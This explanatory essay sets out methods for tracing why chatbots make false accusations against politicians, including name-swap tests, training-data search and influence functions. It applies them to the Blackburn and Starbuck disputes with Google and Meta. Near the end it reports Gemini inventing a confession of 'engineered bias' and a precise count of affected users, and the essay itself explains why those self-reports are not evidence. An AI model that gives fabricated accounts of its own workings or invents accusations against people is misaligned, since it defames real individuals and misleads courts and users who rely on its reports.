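*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) outlines a related test for a city government's chatbot. Each prompt imitates a resident's question and attaches a fake controversy, such as a crime or plagiarism, to a named political figure. The proposed score is the share of replies that contain a fake controversy. A grader would have to apply this score carefully, because a reply that correctly rejects the accusation may also mention it. The tester also can't identify the cause without repeating the same controversy with different names.

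A tester can also remove the name from the question. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of how language models present political information, includes instructions for replacing a party's name with a placeholder, and the same could be done with a politician's name in a question about an accusation. If a chatbot invents details about "[POLITICIAN]", the name can't be the reason, though the odd wording may make the chatbot more cautious than an ordinary question would.

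### Asking other models

If models from several companies make the same false claim, they may have learned it from the same text. But their agreement is strong evidence of this only if it would be unlikely to happen by chance, which depends on how many plausible wrong answers there are.

Models agree most when they have few options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. A user who checks an accusation with several chatbots and accepts the most common answer could be misled in the same way.

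Models are less likely to agree on an invented detail when there are many possibilities. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 96% of academic references supplied by three or more models matched real works, compared with about one in six of those supplied by only one model. So models seldom invented the same reference. Predictable names are an exception. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model.

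If answers about a politician agree only on a vague accusation such as "corruption", that is weak evidence of a shared source, but agreement on an unusual sum, date and accuser is much stronger evidence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they had the same developer or a similar design. Two Llama models, one built on the other, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of such questions, compared with the third expected from random choices. Two chatbots with different names may run on the same underlying model, in which case their agreement adds almost no evidence.

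More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when they came from different developers. This could be because their training text was similar, but it could also be because accurate models make mistakes only when a wrong answer is especially plausible.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5-14B repeated it in every answer. The two results are compatible because Tan's percentage is a share of all these questions, including those Llama answered correctly or inconsistently, while the other study counted only questions that both models got wrong.

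*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure agreement over repeated answers. It pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other and calculates

agreement = pairs with the same wrong answer / pairs with at least one wrong answer

Suppose two models each answer the question about Varnholt five times. Four of the first model's answers and three of the second's wrongly blame a theft, and the rest are correct. Of the 25 possible pairs of answers, one from each model, 12 contain the same wrong answer and two contain only correct answers. The agreement excludes those two correct pairs, so it is 12/23, or 52%. The study compares such figures with the agreement expected from each model's error rate and from how often other models' wrong answers coincide, which partly allows for obvious guesses.

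The most useful comparison is between models whose training data ended before a rumour began and models whose training data ended afterwards. If an earlier model makes the rumoured claim in response to a neutral question with search off, it must be fabricating it. If only the later models make the claim, they probably learned it from their training data, although they also differ from earlier models in other ways.

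### A worked example

Suppose a tester investigates three chatbots that have each falsely accused Varnholt of theft. With search off and no system prompt of the tester's own, the tester collects 100 answers to each of the following:

- a neutral question: "Why did Ilse Varnholt leave the hospital charity?"
- a leading question: "How much did Ilse Varnholt steal from the hospital charity?"
- the neutral question with the name Edda Quillfeld, another invented mayor, who is as well known as Varnholt, belongs to a rival party and also left a hospital charity when her term ended
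- the neutral question about Varnholt, put to a second model from a different company

The table shows how many answers in each set of 100 falsely accuse the mayor of theft. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 64 | 3 | 31 |
| Leading question | 71 | 66 | 58 |
| Swapped name | 2 | 4 | 29 |
| Second model | 57 | 2 | 6 |

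Chatbot A's results suggest that it learned the false accusation from its training data. It often accuses Varnholt without any prompting but hardly ever accuses Quillfeld, a gap of 62 percentage points with a standard error of about five. The second model makes the same accusation, which suggests that both learned it from similar text.

The rival explanation is that both models confused true facts. Varnholt left the charity in the same spring as a museum theft, so the training data may have linked her name with a theft even if no article accused her. The tester can compare the details in the false answers. If both answers include the same missing sum, and no accurate article contains it, a learned falsehood is much more likely. If they include details of the real museum theft but name Varnholt as the thief, confusion is the better explanation.

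**Chatbot B's results favour steering as the cause.** It rarely makes the accusation unless the question assumes that she stole, in which case it does so in two-thirds of its answers.

But chatbot B may have learned the rumour and repeat it only when a question brings it up. The tester can check by asking how much Quillfeld stole. If about 66 of 100 answers accuse her too, the leading wording is probably enough to produce the accusation. If only five do, the chatbot has probably learned to connect Varnholt with theft, and the leading question triggered that association. In that case, training it to challenge false premises would help, but the rumour would remain in its weights.

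**Chatbot C's results favour fabrication.** It produces the accusation about equally often for both mayors when the question is neutral. The gap is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.5, so there is no evidence that the claim is specific to Varnholt. The model may be filling in a scandal as the reason a mayor left a charity.

A hidden instruction could produce the same pattern. Some services add their own system prompt even when the tester supplies none, and an instruction to mention controversies would affect answers about both mayors but not the second company's model. If chatbot C uses an open model, the tester can download the weights and run it without any system prompt. The accusations should disappear if an instruction caused them and continue if they are fabrications by the model.

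It would be better to divide each set of 100 answers among ten wordings of the question than to use one wording throughout. A hundred answers to one wording give a precise rate for that wording, but a small change in phrasing could change the rate. All ten wordings of the leading question should keep its false premise, and all ten wordings of the neutral question should leave it out.

Real results will often be mixed. If a chatbot accuses Varnholt in 30 of 100 answers to the neutral question and 75 of 100 to the leading one, the leading wording accounts for the extra 45, but the tester would need the other comparisons to explain the first 30.

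## Tracing a false claim back to training text

Varying the question can suggest that a model learned a false claim from its training data, but identifying the source text requires searching that data.

### Three classes of error

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, carried out such searches for errors by real models. They collected about 150,000 answers from 14 language models, used automatic checks to find false statements, and looked for the source of some of them in large text collections. They sorted the errors into three classes:

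- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the training data contained a false version, or a statement that becomes false out of context.
- **Type C:** the training data contained neither the correct fact nor a false version.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. A corpus may include accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that falsely say he was born in Kenya. If a model trained on this corpus answers "Kenya", both labels apply.

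Type B is close to a learned falsehood, and Type C is a fabrication unless the claim came from a prompt or web page. An error that is only Type A is usually a fabrication too, because the training text contained the truth and not the false version. ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, the whistleblower in a bribery scandal, as guilty of bribery. That error would be Type A if the model's training text included accurate reports of the scandal.

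None of the three classes covers the wording of the prompt, which matters in two of the study's main cases.

### Senators, invented meetings and software packages

The prompts about US senators asked whether any had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The right answer was always no, but models often said yes and misstated a senator's education. The researchers analysed 500 of these errors from Llama and OLMo models. For the Llama models, they often found the senator's correct education in the corpus they searched, which makes those errors Type A.

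The form of the question probably contributed. Once a model has answered "Yes", it has to name somebody, and any name will be wrong. The same model might answer correctly if someone asked where the senator studied.

The search could also miss Type B errors. To confirm one, the researchers looked for the false claim in a sample of ten documents. If the claim appears in only one in 100 of the documents that mention both the senator and the wrong college, a random sample of ten will miss it about 90% of the time.

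Other prompts asked about a "famous meeting" between two people whose lives never overlapped, such as James Watt and Friedrich Nietzsche. The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely shared a document, so the models probably hadn't learned these stories from the corpus. But the prompts were leading questions that assumed the meeting had happened, and the models fabricated the details. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one accepted 27% of the meetings, while the smallest and largest rejected almost all of them.

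The third case concerned software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that a program loads by name. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist in the official index for the Python language. The researchers searched for these names in public text collections, with these results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Text searched | Invented names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma, its own corpus | 28 of 73 (38%) |
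| Llama 2 70B | C4, a substitute | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText, a substitute | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4, a substitute | 21 of 29 (72%) |

The 72% is the highest figure in the study, but it comes from only 29 names, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 54% to 85%.

The researchers read some of the matching documents and found that many of the names were real in their original setting. They referred to things like a module in somebody's private project, an outdated package or part of a program in another language. The models had used these names where they didn't belong. A model could similarly take a line about a politician from a satirical article and repeat it as news.

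All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The method matters more now, because it works for any model whose training corpus someone can search.

### How much a match proves

A matching text need not have caused the output. Ravichander and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, and how far a match supports a causal explanation depends on how often one would turn up by coincidence:

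odds after a match = odds before × P(match if learned) / P(match if made up)

A match in the training text is stronger evidence that a model learned a claim when the claim is specific. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the model learned a claim or made it up. For a vague claim, such as "a mayor resigned over money", a search might find a match 95% of the time if the model had learned it and 60% of the time if it hadn't. A match would then raise the probability that the model learned the claim only from 50% to 61%. For the claim that Ilse Varnholt, the invented mayor, left a charity over a missing 40,000 euros, a search might find a match 80% of the time if the model had learned it and 1% of the time if it hadn't. A match would then raise the probability from 50% to 99%.

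Some of the invented package names, such as "container" and "my_class", are more like the vague claim. Interpreting the 72% requires knowing how many equally plausible names that no model produced also appear in C4.

A failed search isn't conclusive either. Using the same figures for the claim about the 40,000 euros, finding no match would still leave a 17% chance that the model had learned the claim, perhaps from an article with different wording.

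The substitute corpora add more uncertainty. The developers of Llama and GPT-4 had not published their training data, so the researchers searched public collections that might overlap with it. A match in these collections shows that a name was in circulation, but not that the model trained on that document. The lack of a match is even weaker evidence, because the real training data may include many other sources. OLMo's 38% is therefore the most reliable of the package figures, though also the lowest.

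A search can look for associations as well as complete claims. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) takes phrases that trigger a false answer from OLMo and calculates

association = documents with both the trigger and the false answer / documents with the trigger

One way to trace a false claim is to measure what share of the documents naming a person also mention the subject of the claim, then compare that share with how reliably the model repeats the claim. Suppose 2,000 documents name a public figure, Varnholt, and 300 of them also mention a theft at a museum. The share is 15%, even if all 300 describe the theft accurately. This overlap could help explain why a model wrongly connects Varnholt with the theft when no article makes that claim.

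### Searching trillions of words

Searching the whole corpus for every phrase would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (2024) solves this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the part it searches, about 42 times for a list of 4.6 trillion positions. The index needs seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the 5 trillion tokens that the developers indexed.

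Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this index to compare a chatbot's answers with its full training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo models, offers the tool to the public. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the longer and more unusual ones, up to about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens.
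3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and duplicate documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer.

For one OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, including the examples from later stages of training. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

If OLMo said that Varnholt "stepped down in April over a missing 40,000 euros", the tool might match only "stepped down in April" and return ten articles about other people. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The second warning is especially important for accusations, because a link to a document can make a rumour look well sourced.

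Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. In longer snippets, each new name broke up the matching text, and the true source no longer ranked first. A rumour that a model rewords poses the same problem.

Searching by name can also be unreliable. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that articles also call "Buffalo" or "the team". Searching for the full name misses those mentions, while searching for "Buffalo" also returns articles about the city. The researchers used software to label every mention in Wikipedia with the person or thing it referred to. Searching by label worked better than searching by text for 66% to 80% of the subjects. For Varnholt, searching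 by label could find articles that call her only "the mayor" and leave out those about Erik Varnholt, the unrelated bookkeeper.

### Estimating the effect of removing a document

The direct way to find out whether a document caused an answer is to remove it, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for each of several billion documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula as

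I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training document and q is the answer under investigation.
- L is the training penalty.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how much the penalty would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly.
- H is the Hessian, which describes how the average penalty curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it.

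Dividing I by the number of training documents estimates how much the answer's penalty would increase if the document were absent. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

Suppose a model with a single weight w is trained on the 100 invented articles about Varnholt's departure, 30 of which falsely blame a theft. The model blames the theft with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which training has set to 30%. The gradient is −0.7 for an article that blames the theft and 0.3 for one that gives the true reason. The Hessian is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

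For an article that blames the theft, the influence on the false answer is (−0.7 × −0.7)/0.21, or 2.33. Removing the article should therefore increase the false answer's penalty by 0.0233. Retraining on the other 99 articles would increase it by 0.0239, so the estimate is close. For an accurate article, the influence is (−0.7 × 0.3)/0.21, or −1, so removing it would make the false answer slightly more likely.

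The estimate is much less accurate for all 30 false articles together. Adding up their individual effects suggests that removing them would cut the probability that the model mentions the theft from 30% to 15%, but retraining without them would cut it to zero. Each copy of a widespread rumour can therefore have little influence even if the copies together cause the false answer.

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible penalty, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers usually stop earlier. Random differences between training runs can change the result as well.

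### Why the most influential text may not state the fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Google researchers Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared an influence method with an ordinary search that matches words. They applied the influence method to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data.

The word search was better than the influence method at finding passages that stated a fact. It put at least one in its top ten for 85% of the facts, compared with 52% for the influence method. The researchers then gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage. The influence method's top passages increased the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, while those from the word search increased it by 0.83%. The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that most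 influence the model's answer.

Some influential passages share only part of a name with the question. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name.

The extra training step measures how a passage affects a model that has already finished training. If the model learned a fact thoroughly from a passage early on, training on that passage again may barely change the model. A low score therefore doesn't prove the passage was unimportant the first time. Chang and colleagues also found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models became larger and trained on more text.

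They also examined 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of these, the influence method found a passage that supported the model's answer, but many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. Most of the influential passages for wrong answers matched only part of the question, which suggests that the model was guessing. Accusations against politicians may follow a different pattern, because people spread far more false text about politicians' conduct than about where a park is or what language somebody speaks.

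### Advances in 2026

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores by training small models with and without the relevant text. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare.

The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts its corpus covered well. The model trained without the sentences still got about 400 of those 660 right. For the facts it lost, 19% of the ten most influential sentences contained both names, while 66% contained just one. So deleting every article that accuses Varnholt might not stop a model from accusing her, if it can infer the accusation from other text.

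A false claim is harder to trace when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents stated each one. TRAK, a widely used tracing method, found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced this to almost zero.

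Part of the problem is that the usual training penalty has a tiny gradient for words that the model already predicts confidently:

gradient of usual penalty = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds penalty

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the word. At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the other gradient. The key words in a rumour the model has learned well may therefore contribute little to the scores. Averaging the scores over a whole document reduces their contribution further.

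Switching to the log-odds penalty and counting only each document's highest-scoring words increased the share of true sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading lookalikes, the share rose from 1% to 100%. These tests used invented facts with clear sources, so the gains may be smaller for a rumour that appears in thousands of slightly different versions. But the log-odds penalty also improved results on an older test that used real facts.

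*LoRIF* (2026) compresses the gradients enough to estimate influence in a model with 70 billion weights. *DataDignity* (2026) trains models on invented encyclopedia articles and adds decoys on the same topics with the key facts removed. When questions were disguised, for example by asking the model to play a role, a ranking program built for the task placed 13 percentage points more of the true sources in its top ten than the best ordinary search did.

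Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) builds tracing into the model itself, so users can follow any part of an answer back to the model's training data. This tracing works only on answers from that model.

### HART looks for evidence outside the corpus

Some systems described as tracing hallucinations don't search for their origin. *HART* (Liang, 2026) describes a program that labels a false passage's type and likely cause and retrieves evidence about the claim from Wikipedia and official websites. If a chatbot falsely said that a public figure had left her charity over a theft, the program might find the charity's minutes. The minutes would help correct the claim, but they would not show where the model got it.

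HART ranked suitable evidence first for 80% of false passages from a Qwen model and 75% of those from a Mistral model. An ordinary word search did so for about 10%. However, the pool of 34,943 documents consisted of evidence the researchers had already gathered for errors in their dataset, so finding the right page on the open web would be much harder.

The labels for the causes of errors are less convincing. A language model proposed them and people corrected them, but nobody checked them against the models' training data. A classifier trained to predict the labels from the text alone was 83% accurate. About 84% of the errors had the same label, "fabrication heuristic", so giving every error that label would be about as accurate.

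HART is useful for fact-checking, but a classifier that reads only the answer can give little evidence of why a model made a false claim.

### What a lab with the full corpus could establish

A lab can start by checking whether an answer came from training. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from its training or from the text it was given. The classifier scored up to 0.96 on three open models, where 1 is perfect. Outsiders can run this test only on models whose weights are public.

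If the answer came from training, the lab can search the model's actual training corpus, including the examples and feedback from later training. It could also label every mention of a person, as Gottesman and colleagues did. This took them five days on eight high-end chips for 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, 4.6 trillion tokens would take about a week on 8,000 chips, which a large lab could do, though it would be expensive.

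Labs have reasons to keep training data secret, including copyright and personal information. But a lab could let an independent examiner search the data for one disputed claim and publish only the number of matches, their dates and whether they assert the claim.

The lab could then test whether the matching documents caused the claim. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2. Ai2 had published the model's training corpus, along with copies of the model saved at different points in training. The researchers started from one of these copies, replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, and repeated the next stretch of training.

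The models then got fewer of the target facts right, but they still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the models from learning the facts at all, though this meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents in that stretch. Even exact repeats of the original training gave slightly different results, so the researchers ran each version five times.

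These experiments covered only short stretches early in training. Articles about Varnholt would probably be scattered throughout a corpus, so a lab might have to train from the beginning. The lab could cut the cost by using a smaller model, but a larger one might respond differently.

Suppose the lab trains five small models on the full corpus, five on the corpus without the articles that accuse Varnholt, and five on the corpus without an equal number of unrelated articles. It asks each model 100 times why she left the charity. If about 60% of answers from the first and third groups repeat the accusation but only 5% from the second group do, the articles caused most of the accusations. If the rate in the second group is still about 60%, the accusation must come from something else, such as the association between her name and the museum theft. An outsider who found the same articles online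 could show only that the chatbot might have learned the claim from them.

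## Disputes over the cause: Blackburn, Starbuck and Walters

Hardly anyone who complains about a false answer can search the model's training data, so arguments about the cause usually depend on what the user saved. In three American disputes, the two sides explained the same answers differently. The evidence ranges from a single quoted question to the log of a whole conversation.

### Blackburn and Gemma

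The prompt that Blackburn quoted to Google in October 2025 was only a question about whether anyone had accused her of a particular crime. Gemma's false answer placed the supposed events during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate, but her campaign was in 1998. The links Gemma supplied led to error pages and unrelated news stories.

These details suggest that Gemma made the story up. An existing rumour would probably fit the dates of Blackburn's career, and neither side has pointed to an earlier article that contains the story.

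According to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash*, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice-president for government affairs, replied in a letter that such errors are technical issues that affect people "across the political spectrum". He wrote that anyone could see this by substituting a name with different political associations. He also blamed people who use small developer models to look up facts, or who "enter a misleading premise".

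Gemma's weights are public, so outsiders can test it by swapping the names in a prompt. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, reports the results of such a test in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI* (2025). He writes that only the Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters made the false accusation, while larger Gemma models and other generations did not. The small model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators.

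If that is right, the model was probably making up a scandal for whichever senator it was asked about. This is good evidence against the model having learned a rumour about Blackburn, and against Google having trained Gemma to target conservatives. But Castro, who was arguing against Blackburn's call to shut the models down, doesn't name the other senators or give the number of attempts or the settings. Similar wording also doesn't show that the model accuses members of both parties equally often.

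A fuller test is within reach of anyone with a laptop, since a model with one billion parameters is small enough to run on one. The tester could ask the question 100 times about every senator. In late 2025 there were 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats and allied independents. Suppose the rate of false accusations varies between senators with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the party averages would be

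20 × √(1/53 + 1/47) = 4.0 points

A gap of ten points would then be hard to attribute to chance, while a gap of four would mean little. Asking about each senator 1,000 times would hardly make the comparison more precise, because the number of senators limits the precision.

Google's point about misleading premises doesn't fit the quoted question well. The question names a crime, which may make a false "yes" more likely, but it doesn't assume that anyone made an accusation. A voter who had heard a rumour would ask the same thing. The point fits another of Gemma's answers better. According to Capitol Releases, Blackburn told a Senate hearing that, after Gemma falsely said the activist Robby Starbuck faced an accusation, she asked it whether she had publicly defended him. Gemma falsely answered that she had. If her question came in the same conversation as the false claim about Starbuck, it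 built on a falsehood already in the text.

Blackburn's best argument compares Gemma with Gemini, Google's main chatbot. In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, which "proves that the harm is neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology". The comparison does show that Google could build a product that answered this question without the false claim, at least when somebody tried it, but it doesn't show which difference between the two mattered. Gemini uses larger models, has different later training and can search the web. Castro's report that larger Gemma models also avoided the error suggests that size alone may have been enough.

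The comparison doesn't support Blackburn's allegation of bias. A company that wanted to smear conservatives would have more reason to do it through its main chatbot than through a small model for developers. In her letters, Blackburn names two victims, herself and Starbuck. Both are conservatives, so their cases can't establish that liberals fare better.

Fabrication by a small model is therefore the most likely cause of the answer, though nobody has published a proper test. That doesn't settle whether Google acted responsibly. In a statement reproduced in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, Google said that people must attest to being developers before they use AI Studio, the website that offered Gemma. This is compatible with Blackburn's complaint that Google released a model without safeguards it already knew how to build.

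### What Starbuck and Google allege

Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint in *Starbuck v. Google* (Starbuck, 2025) lists 22 false statements about him that Google's AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October that year, many of them accusing him of serious crimes. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026).

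In a court filing quoted in Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025), Google attributes the statements about Starbuck to "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and objects that he doesn't give his exact prompts. Google also argues that he can't sue over answers that he "himself elicited". Mind Matters (2025) mocks this position as blaming the victim for asking the wrong question. Starbuck's lawyer called the argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming", according to Brittain's *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (2025).

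The complaint indicates what some of the prompts were. One of the 22 statements answered a question about how many victims Starbuck had, which was a leading question because he had none. Another answered a neutral question about whether anyone had accused him of a certain crime, much like the question about Blackburn. Several other false answers followed requests to elaborate, so the chatbot was adding to claims it had already made. Google's explanation therefore fits some of the statements, but it can't be the whole explanation if a neutral question was enough to produce a false answer.

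Answers that other people received would be better evidence. Starbuck alleges that a member of a mothers' group called up a false Google AI "biography" of him while the group was deciding whether to support his business causes. He also says Google AI led a stranger to believe, falsely, that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Neither person had an obvious reason to provoke a false answer, but the complaint doesn't name them or give the words they typed.

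A Google spokesperson offered a different defence when Starbuck sued, saying that most of the allegations concerned errors by Bard, an older chatbot, which the company had addressed in 2023 (ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). This is hard to reconcile with the list, in which the first 15 statements appear to come from Gemma and the next six from Gemini. Starbuck attributes the last only to "Google AI". Claims Journal still attributed the disputed statements to Bard in July 2026, and even the complaint describes Gemma as a tool powered by Gemini, although Gemma is a separate family of downloadable models. The confusion matters because Bard, Gemma and Gemini can differ in their training, instructions and access to search.

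Starbuck argues that Google deliberately engineered its AI to harm him. Apart from statements by the chatbots themselves, his main evidence is a comparison from 2023. Bard wrote arguments for putting him to death but refused to do the same for the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This resembles a name-swap test, but the complaint quotes only the request about Ocasio-Cortez, and it describes the text about Starbuck as building on false claims Bard had already made about him. The two conversations may therefore have differed in much more than the name. A fair comparison would give Bard identical prompts in new conversations, many times for each person.

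Google answered the charge of bias by citing an independent study that found its model the least biased, but it did not identify the study, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. In any case, a low average bias score would be weak evidence of whether a model repeatedly makes false claims about one man.

### The ruling of 24 July 2026

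In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the lawsuit but did not decide why the chatbots made the false statements. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could conceivably win. Federal courts apply a stricter test, requiring the allegations to be plausible. Adams wrote that the ruling did not mean she agreed with Starbuck's account. Whether that account is true would be resolved after discovery, in which each side can demand the other's records.

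For the motion, both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he will have to prove "actual malice". In American law this means the people responsible for a statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck's lawyers sent Google written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the notices, but reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached employees who could have acted.

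The cause of the statements could make a large difference here. If the notices mentioned the Capitol riot, Google could have tested its chatbots for that claim. If a model invents a new accuser in each conversation, the notices could not have identified future accusers, but Google could still have learned from them that its models were prone to inventing accusations against Starbuck.

A company can also act on false claims without knowing their cause. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over false claims by its chatbot, Meta AI. In his complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), he says that Meta responded to his warnings by removing his name from the chatbot's written answers, but that a voice feature was making false claims about him that month. He concludes that Meta's training data had retained the falsehoods. The episode suggests only that blocking his name in one product left the underlying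 problem in place, since the voice feature could equally have been fabricating the claims.

The July decision is the latest reported ruling in the Google case. In September, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examined the most unusual part of the case, the theory that a chatbot's own statements can help prove its maker's malice.

### Many accusations that change and one that returns

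Most of the 22 statements look like fabrications. The complaint describes invented accusers whose names, dates and circumstances change between answers. The first name Jessica appears in answers on five dates, with two different surnames or none, and with a different false story each time. This looks more like a model generating a common American first name than one repeating a rumour from its training data.

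Some details persisted across answers, such as a nonexistent magazine article that both Gemma and Gemini cited. The two models come from the same company and may share a tendency to invent this article, but a user could also have seen it in one chatbot's answer and mentioned it in a question to the other.

Four of the 22 statements, dated 15, 20, 21 and 27 August 2025, make the false claim about the Capitol riot. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee on the day of the riot. The claim resembles what he says Meta AI told people a year earlier. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes the two companies' errors as "at least largely different", which is fair for the lists as a whole but not for this claim.

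There are several possible explanations, and the published evidence doesn't decide between them.

News stories about Starbuck's lawsuit against Meta, such as Fortune's, repeated the false claim he was suing over. A model trained on them could have learned to associate Starbuck with the claim without learning that he denied it. This is unlikely for Gemma, at least if the chatbot ran on Gemma 3, because that family's training text ends in August 2024 and Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025. Gemini might have found the coverage through a web search.

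The claim was on X by 5 August 2024, when a user posted a screenshot of Meta AI's answer. That may have been just early enough to be in Gemma 3's training text, but the post had only about 600 views by the time of the lawsuit, and the claim was inside an image. The post also can't explain why Meta AI made the claim in the first place.

Both companies' models might have learned from an article from before August 2024 that wrongly or ambiguously linked Starbuck with the riot. Neither complaint identifies such an article.

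The claim may have been a stereotyped guess. Text about conservative activists often mentions 6 January, so models from two companies could make the same guess about Starbuck, whom their training data described mainly as a conservative activist. The false details in Google's answers varied, including whether he was near the Capitol or in its doorway and what evidence supposedly placed him there.

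Starbuck had sued Meta over this claim, so he and his colleagues had good reason to ask Google's chatbots about it. The four entries on the list might mean that somebody raised the subject four times, not that the chatbots repeatedly produced the claim unprompted.

The simplest explanation seems to be that repeated questions about the riot drew out a guess, since this requires no undiscovered article and allows the details to vary. It is also easy to test, because anyone can download Llama 3.1, which Meta's chatbot was using according to the complaint against the company, and Gemma 2, which Google released in June 2024. Both models came out before the screenshot appeared on X. A tester could ask each model, without web search, where Starbuck was on 6 January 2021, then ask the same question about equally well-known conservative activists who stayed at home.

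If the older models place all the activists at the Capitol, they are generating the claim from a stereotype. If they consistently place only Starbuck there, older text is the better explanation. If only the newer models produce the claim, the events of August 2024 are worth reconsidering as a cause.

### A chatbot's confession as evidence

Starbuck's theory of deliberate engineering relies heavily on text the chatbots generated about themselves. In September 2025, Gemini produced text attributing its false statements about him to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with. It also produced a claim that it had delivered false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

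Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly says false things about him. Judge Adams declined to reject the chatbot's statements before discovery, reasoning that it might be able to track its users and examine its own design. The Volokh Conspiracy had already called the supposed admissions "red herrings" that are not even evidence of the facts.

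Gemini's own statements are almost worthless on their own as evidence of the cause. Neither a model's weights nor the text it receives would normally contain a record of other users' conversations or of what executives intended. Gemini could have known the number of recipients only if it had access to a count through a search or some internal tool. A model can make up a seven-digit figure as easily as a round number, so the figure's precision doesn't show that it came from a database.

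The complaint also gives this figure in an account of answers from 9 September and repeats it as the total on the date of filing, 22 October. A real running total would have been very unlikely to stay at exactly 2,843,917 for six weeks while, according to Starbuck, the false statements continued.

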